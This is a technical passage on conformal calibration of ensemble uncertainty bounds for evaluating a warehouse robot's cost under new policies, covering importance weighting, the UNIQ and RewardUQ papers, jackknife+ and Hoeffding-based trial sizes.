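An episode with a mean prediction of 12, a spread of 2 and a real cost of 17 has a score of 2.5. If the real cost had been 8, the score would be −2. The score keeps its sign because the real cost can exceed an upper bound only when the mean prediction is too low.

The owner then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets $k$ to the one at position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of reserved episodes and $1-\delta$ is the target. With 99 episodes and a target of 95%, this is the 95th score. If that score is 3.1, a new shift with a mean prediction of 14 and a spread of 2 gets an upper bound of 20.2. With the same target but fewer than 19 reserved episodes, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so $k$ is infinite.

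The proof only counts ranks. After training, the ensemble is fixed, so each score depends only on its own episode. If the 99 reserved episodes and the next one are exchangeable, their 100 scores are too, and the next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The bound fails only if the next score is above the 95th smallest reserved score, which gives it a rank from 96 to 100. This happens 5% of the time, or less if scores can tie. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, give the general result, which here becomes

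$$1-\delta\;\le\;\Pr\big[Y_{n+1}\le\bar q_{n+1}+k\,s_{n+1}\big]\;\le\;1-\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit assumes that no scores tie.

Work shifts under the same controller are likely to be exchangeable, at least until the warehouse changes its layout or enters its busy season. The same is not true of the ensemble members' predictions and the real cost.

The proof uses no property of the spread except that it isn't zero, so the guarantee comes entirely from the held-out errors. The owner could replace every spread with 1, or with a random positive number, and still get 95% coverage. If all spreads were ten times smaller, all scores would be ten times larger and the bound would stay the same, so the spread's arbitrary scale is no longer a problem after calibration. Calibration also accounts for error that all members share on familiar shifts, because if they all predict 10 too low,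 the scores include that 10.

The spread determines only how the margin varies between shifts. If the spread tracks the true error well, quiet shifts get small margins and busy ones get large ones. If it ranks shifts badly, coverage is still 95% overall, but some margins are needlessly large and others too small.

### What the 95% refers to

Coverage is an average over shifts. Suppose one shift in ten includes a solvent delivery. A bound that holds on all ordinary shifts but only half of the solvent shifts still has 95% coverage, although it is unreliable on the solvent shifts, where a failure would be most serious.

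Coverage is also an average over the choice of reserved episodes. With 99 independent episodes and no ties, the coverage of a particular $k$ on future shifts has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points and is below 90% in about one case in forty.

The bound's most important limit is that it applies to the next episode's realized cost, not the policy's average cost. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) distinguishes a prediction interval, which should contain a single outcome, from a confidence interval, which should contain an average. For the owner's budget of 20, the two can lead to opposite decisions. If 96% of shifts cost 10 and the rest cost 400, a bound of 10 holds for 96% of shifts, but the policy cost is 25.6. If half the shifts cost 0 and half cost 30, and nothing predicts which, the policy cost is only 15, but a 95% bound on the next shift must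 be at least 30.

The total reward of a single episode is easy to confuse with the expected total. Foffano and colleagues calibrate their interval on the totals of single episodes, so their proof covers the next episode's total. However, they describe it as an interval for the policy's value, which they define as an expected total reward.

To calibrate predictions of policy cost in the same way, the owner would need dozens of comparable policies with known real costs, and the new policy would have to be exchangeable with them. A robot manufacturer with many customers might have such records, but one warehouse's log doesn't contain them.

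### Reweighting the log for a new policy

A new policy breaks exchangeability because its episodes come from a different distribution. Gustafsson and colleagues found that conformal methods, despite their theoretical guarantees, also became overconfident on many of the study's shifted datasets.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift. Each reserved episode gets a weight $w_i$, which is the probability of its starting state and total cost under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. Its share of the total weight is

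$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+w_{n+1}} .$$

The next episode also has a share, $p_{n+1}$, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The owner adds up the shares in order of increasing score and uses the score at which the sum reaches 95%. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. The next episode's weight depends on its unknown cost, so the owner tests each possible cost and takes the highest one the rule accepts. Foffano and colleagues prove coverage for any score, so the owner can use the error divided by the spread.

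For a complete path of states and actions, the ratio of probabilities is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ the old one and $H$ the number of steps. The transition probabilities cancel because the warehouse responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The weight $w$ is the average of this product over the old policy's paths with the same starting state and total cost.

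The product can grow quickly with the length of the path. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action, the product is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$ after 100 steps. When all 99 reserved episodes have a weight of 1, a next episode with a weight above $99/19\approx5.2$ has more than 5% of the total. The reserved episodes' shares then add up to less than 95%, so the bound is infinite. At a ratio of 1.1 per step, the weight passes this threshold after 18 steps.

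An infinite bound is useless for approving a policy, but it shows that the log has too little data about what the new policy does. An ensemble would give a small margin from the same log if its members agreed on a wrong cost.

This warning doesn't always appear. If the old controller never enters the narrow aisle, the ratio for a path through it has zero in the denominator. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every outcome possible under the new policy is also possible under the old one. If the owner estimates the weights from logged episodes alone, the weights may all look moderate, because no logged episode contains the aisle.

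### When the weights are estimates

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out that exact weights are usually unavailable. The warehouse owner may know the old controller's action probabilities, but not those of staff with a remote control. With estimated weights $\hat w$, the guarantee falls to

$$1-\delta-\Delta_w,\qquad \Delta_w=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big|\hat w-w\big| .$$

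With $\Delta_w=0.1$, a nominal 95% bound is guaranteed to hold only 85% of the time, and the owner can't calculate $\Delta_w$ without the true weights. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) proved this result for single decisions, and Foffano and colleagues adapted it to sequences.

Foffano and colleagues also calculate how many episodes guarantee accurate weights. If the product of ratios can range from 0 to 13,800, estimating one weight to within 1 at 95% confidence takes about 350 million episodes with the same starting state and total cost. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough if extreme products are rare.

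Their experiments show that the method can work when the policies are similar enough. In the simulation, a shop orders stock each day. The old policy orders a random amount 40% of the time and the best amount otherwise. The new policies work the same way but order randomly between 15% and 65% of the time. Over 20 steps, a conformal method with a standard score kept coverage at the 90% target for all new policies, but its intervals grew wide when the new policy differed from the old one. New scores that treat the two ends of the interval separately gave shorter intervals and better coverage.

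In a 40-step test, the conformal methods did better than importance sampling with a bootstrap, whose coverage fell rapidly as the policies became more different. Foffano and colleagues plot the coverage but don't list the figures. The product of ratios in this test could reach about 270 million, but averaging over paths with the same total makes the weights less extreme. The old policy also tried every possible order at random, whereas the warehouse controller never tries the narrow aisle.

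Zhang and colleagues select among logged cases instead of modelling how costs are distributed. For a single decision, their method draws a random action for each logged case, with probabilities proportional to $\pi/\pi_b$, and keeps the case only if the logged action matches. In any situation, the outcomes of the kept cases then have the distribution that the new policy would produce. The method still weights the kept cases, but only to correct for some situations being kept more often than others.

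If the action probabilities of the logging policy are known, as in a randomized study, this guarantees coverage for any sample size. If they must be estimated, coverage is correct only in the limit of large samples. In a simulation with 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, the method reached the target in every setting, while direct weighting fell short when its model of the outcomes was wrong.

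*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses a similar approach for a fixed decision rule. It calibrates on cases where the logged action matches the rule's choice, and weights each case by the inverse of that action's probability. If staff chose between the aisles at random and took the narrow one 10% of the time, each narrow-aisle trip would have a weight of 10.

For long episodes, keeping only matching cases discards almost all of the data. If the logged action matches the new policy's action 95% of the time at each step, only 0.6% of 100-step episodes match throughout. From a log of 5,000 episodes, the owner would keep about 30.

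### UNIQ calibrates one-step errors

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) combines conformal calibration with an ensemble in offline reinforcement learning. It predicts future reward and builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values without evaluating actions outside the logged data.

UNIQ reserves a random 20% of the logged transitions. For each one, it calculates how far the ensemble's mean value function $\bar V$ is from being consistent over one step:

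$$\alpha_i=\big|r_i+\gamma\bar V(s_i')-\bar V(s_i)\big| .$$

The method takes the 90% quantile $\hat q$ of the held-out residuals and divides the ensemble's spread at every state by $\hat q$. Where the scaled spread is high, the method fits a more cautious value. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor, not a guarantee for individual states.

The guarantee covers the residual of another transition drawn at random from the same log, but a small residual doesn't mean the value is right. If $\bar V$ is too high by 10 everywhere, the errors in the current and next states' values nearly cancel, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the residual changes by only 0.1. The reserved transitions also come from the same episodes as the training data, so they don't test the ensemble on new episodes. The method recalculates $\hat q$ every 5,000 training steps and uses it in further training, so the reserved data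 influence the model they are meant to test.

UNIQ also subtracts a margin of $\kappa$ times the spread from the values used as training targets. This is the mean-plus-k rule for rewards, and it doesn't use $\hat q$. Upadhyay set $\kappa$ to 0 for two of the nine datasets and to 0.5 for the other seven.

The paper gives two accounts of this choice. According to the main text, it was based on validation returns on the reserved data, without any new interaction. But reserved transitions from an old policy don't contain a new policy's return. According to the appendix, the choice was based on benchmark scores, which come from running the trained policies in a simulator. The warehouse owner couldn't get such scores. The table shows how much the scores depend on $\kappa$, with one training run per entry.

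| $\kappa$ | Spread divided by $\hat q$? | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, replay | Walker2d, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |
| 1 | No | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 |

The main text attributes the rise in the Hopper replay score from 16.1 to 59.3 to conformal calibration. But the run without calibration used $\kappa=1$, and the run that scored 59.3 used $\kappa=0$. With $\kappa=1$ in both runs, calibration lowered the Hopper replay score from 16.1 to 13.7 and raised the scores on the other three datasets. These differences may be noise, because two runs with apparently identical settings scored 74.7 and 82.5 on Walker2d. A single-member version, which has no spread, averaged 59.1 on the four datasets, almost the same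 as the full method's 59.4.

UNIQ may still be a good learning method. It averaged 85.2 over all nine datasets, with three runs each, compared with a published 81.6 for IQL. But its conformal guarantee doesn't cover the value of the deployed policy.

### How RewardUQ scores uncertain reward models

Researchers can also use held-out data to check a margin without adjusting it. *RewardUQ* (2026) does this for reward models that predict which of two answers people prefer. It compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, and all four produce bounds of the form

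$$\bar r(x,y)\pm\beta\,u(x,y),$$

where $\bar r$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $u$ is its uncertainty. For an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one language model, $u$ is the spread and $\beta$ is 2, so this is again the mean-plus-k rule with a conventional multiplier.

Training has to include a term that keeps rewards centred around zero. Preference data only determine the difference between two answers' rewards, so one member could give every answer 5 points more than another and predict the same preferences. Without the extra term, these constant offsets would inflate the spread.

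To rank the methods, the paper counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ of these are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

If 40 of 80 right predictions and 5 of 20 wrong ones are confident, the score is $40/84-5/36\approx0.34$. The score rewards confidence in right predictions but doesn't measure coverage.

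The reward intervals imply an upper bound on the probability that people prefer an answer, which *RewardUQ* tests with a separate measure. It groups comparisons by this bound and counts an error if people preferred the answer more often than the group's average bound. For example, if a group's average bound is 70% and people preferred the answer in 75% of its comparisons, the error is 5 percentage points.

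This test can miss individual failures. If half the comparisons in a group have a true preference probability of 50% and half have 90%, an upper bound of 70% fails for the 90% half. The average rate is also 70%, so the measured error is zero. A bound of 100% always has zero measured error too, although it rules nothing out.

For two representative language models, the error of the bounds was below 0.01 for all four methods. Across the wider set of models, the error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the 20-network ensemble on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests overfitting as a cause. No method was best throughout, and the choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Starting from a model already trained to predict rewards helped methods that train only a small part on top of it.

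These results are encouraging for ordinary answers, but the paper excludes reinforcement learning by design. Its tests therefore don't include answers that a language model has learned to produce because the reward model overrates them, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles fail on such answers.

### Using the members that missed an episode

Split calibration keeps the reserved episodes out of training, which matters when the log is small. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap avoids this loss by using the episodes missing from each ensemble member's bootstrap sample, about 37% of the log, as held-out data for that member.

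For each logged episode $i$, the owner averages the predictions of only those members that never trained on it. Call this average $m_{-i}$. The held-out error is $R_i=Y_i-m_{-i}(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the information available at the start of the episode. For a new shift with starting information $x$, the owner calculates

$$m_{-i}(x)+R_i\qquad\text{for every } i,$$

sorts the results, and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$ as the upper bound. To let the margin vary with spread, the owner can divide each error by the spread of the members that missed the episode, then multiply it by the same members' spread for the new shift.

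This method needs no extra training, but it needs enough members. With 20 members, any given episode is left out of about seven members' samples. With five, about 10% of episodes appear in every member's sample and so have no held-out prediction. The owner also has to resample whole episodes, because training on half of a shift exposes a member to part of that shift's cost.

The general guarantee is weaker than for split calibration. Under a technical condition on how the number of members is chosen, a nominal 95% bound is guaranteed to hold only 90% of the time. Actual coverage is often close to 95%. The other limits of split calibration remain, because the bound still applies to one episode's realized cost under the logging policy.

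### Testing the policy directly

If the owner can run the new policy, its average cost over trial episodes bounds the policy cost without any model. Suppose the total cost of an episode is always between 0 and 100 and the trials are independent. Let $\bar Y$ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is too low by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[J_c(\pi)\ge\bar Y+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2/100^2}.$$

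Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $t$ to 5 gives $n=200\ln20\approx600$. If 600 trial shifts have an average cost of 15 or less, the owner can be 95% confident that the policy cost is within the budget of 20. Narrowing the margin from 5 to 1 takes 25 times as many trials, or about 15,000.

With the old controller's log of 5,000 episodes, the same formula gives a margin of only 1.7 for the old controller. The owner could also use this log to estimate the new policy's cost by multiplying each episode's cost by its product of ratios. But if a product can be as high as 13,800, the weighted costs range from 0 to 1.38 million, and a margin of 5 would need about 114 billion episodes.

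Trials under the new policy avoid these weights, but the robot may exceed the budget during them, as it may with CAP's adaptive multiplier. The owner has to choose the policy before the trials begin, because 600 shifts are not enough if the results also decide which policy to deploy. Choosing safely among fifty candidates by dividing the allowed failure rate among them takes about 1,400 trials per candidate.

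With a smaller trial of 99 shifts under the new policy, the owner could calibrate $k$ without weights and bound the cost of the next shift, though not the policy cost. Staff could supervise the trial to prevent serious accidents, as long as the owner records a cost for every collision they prevent.
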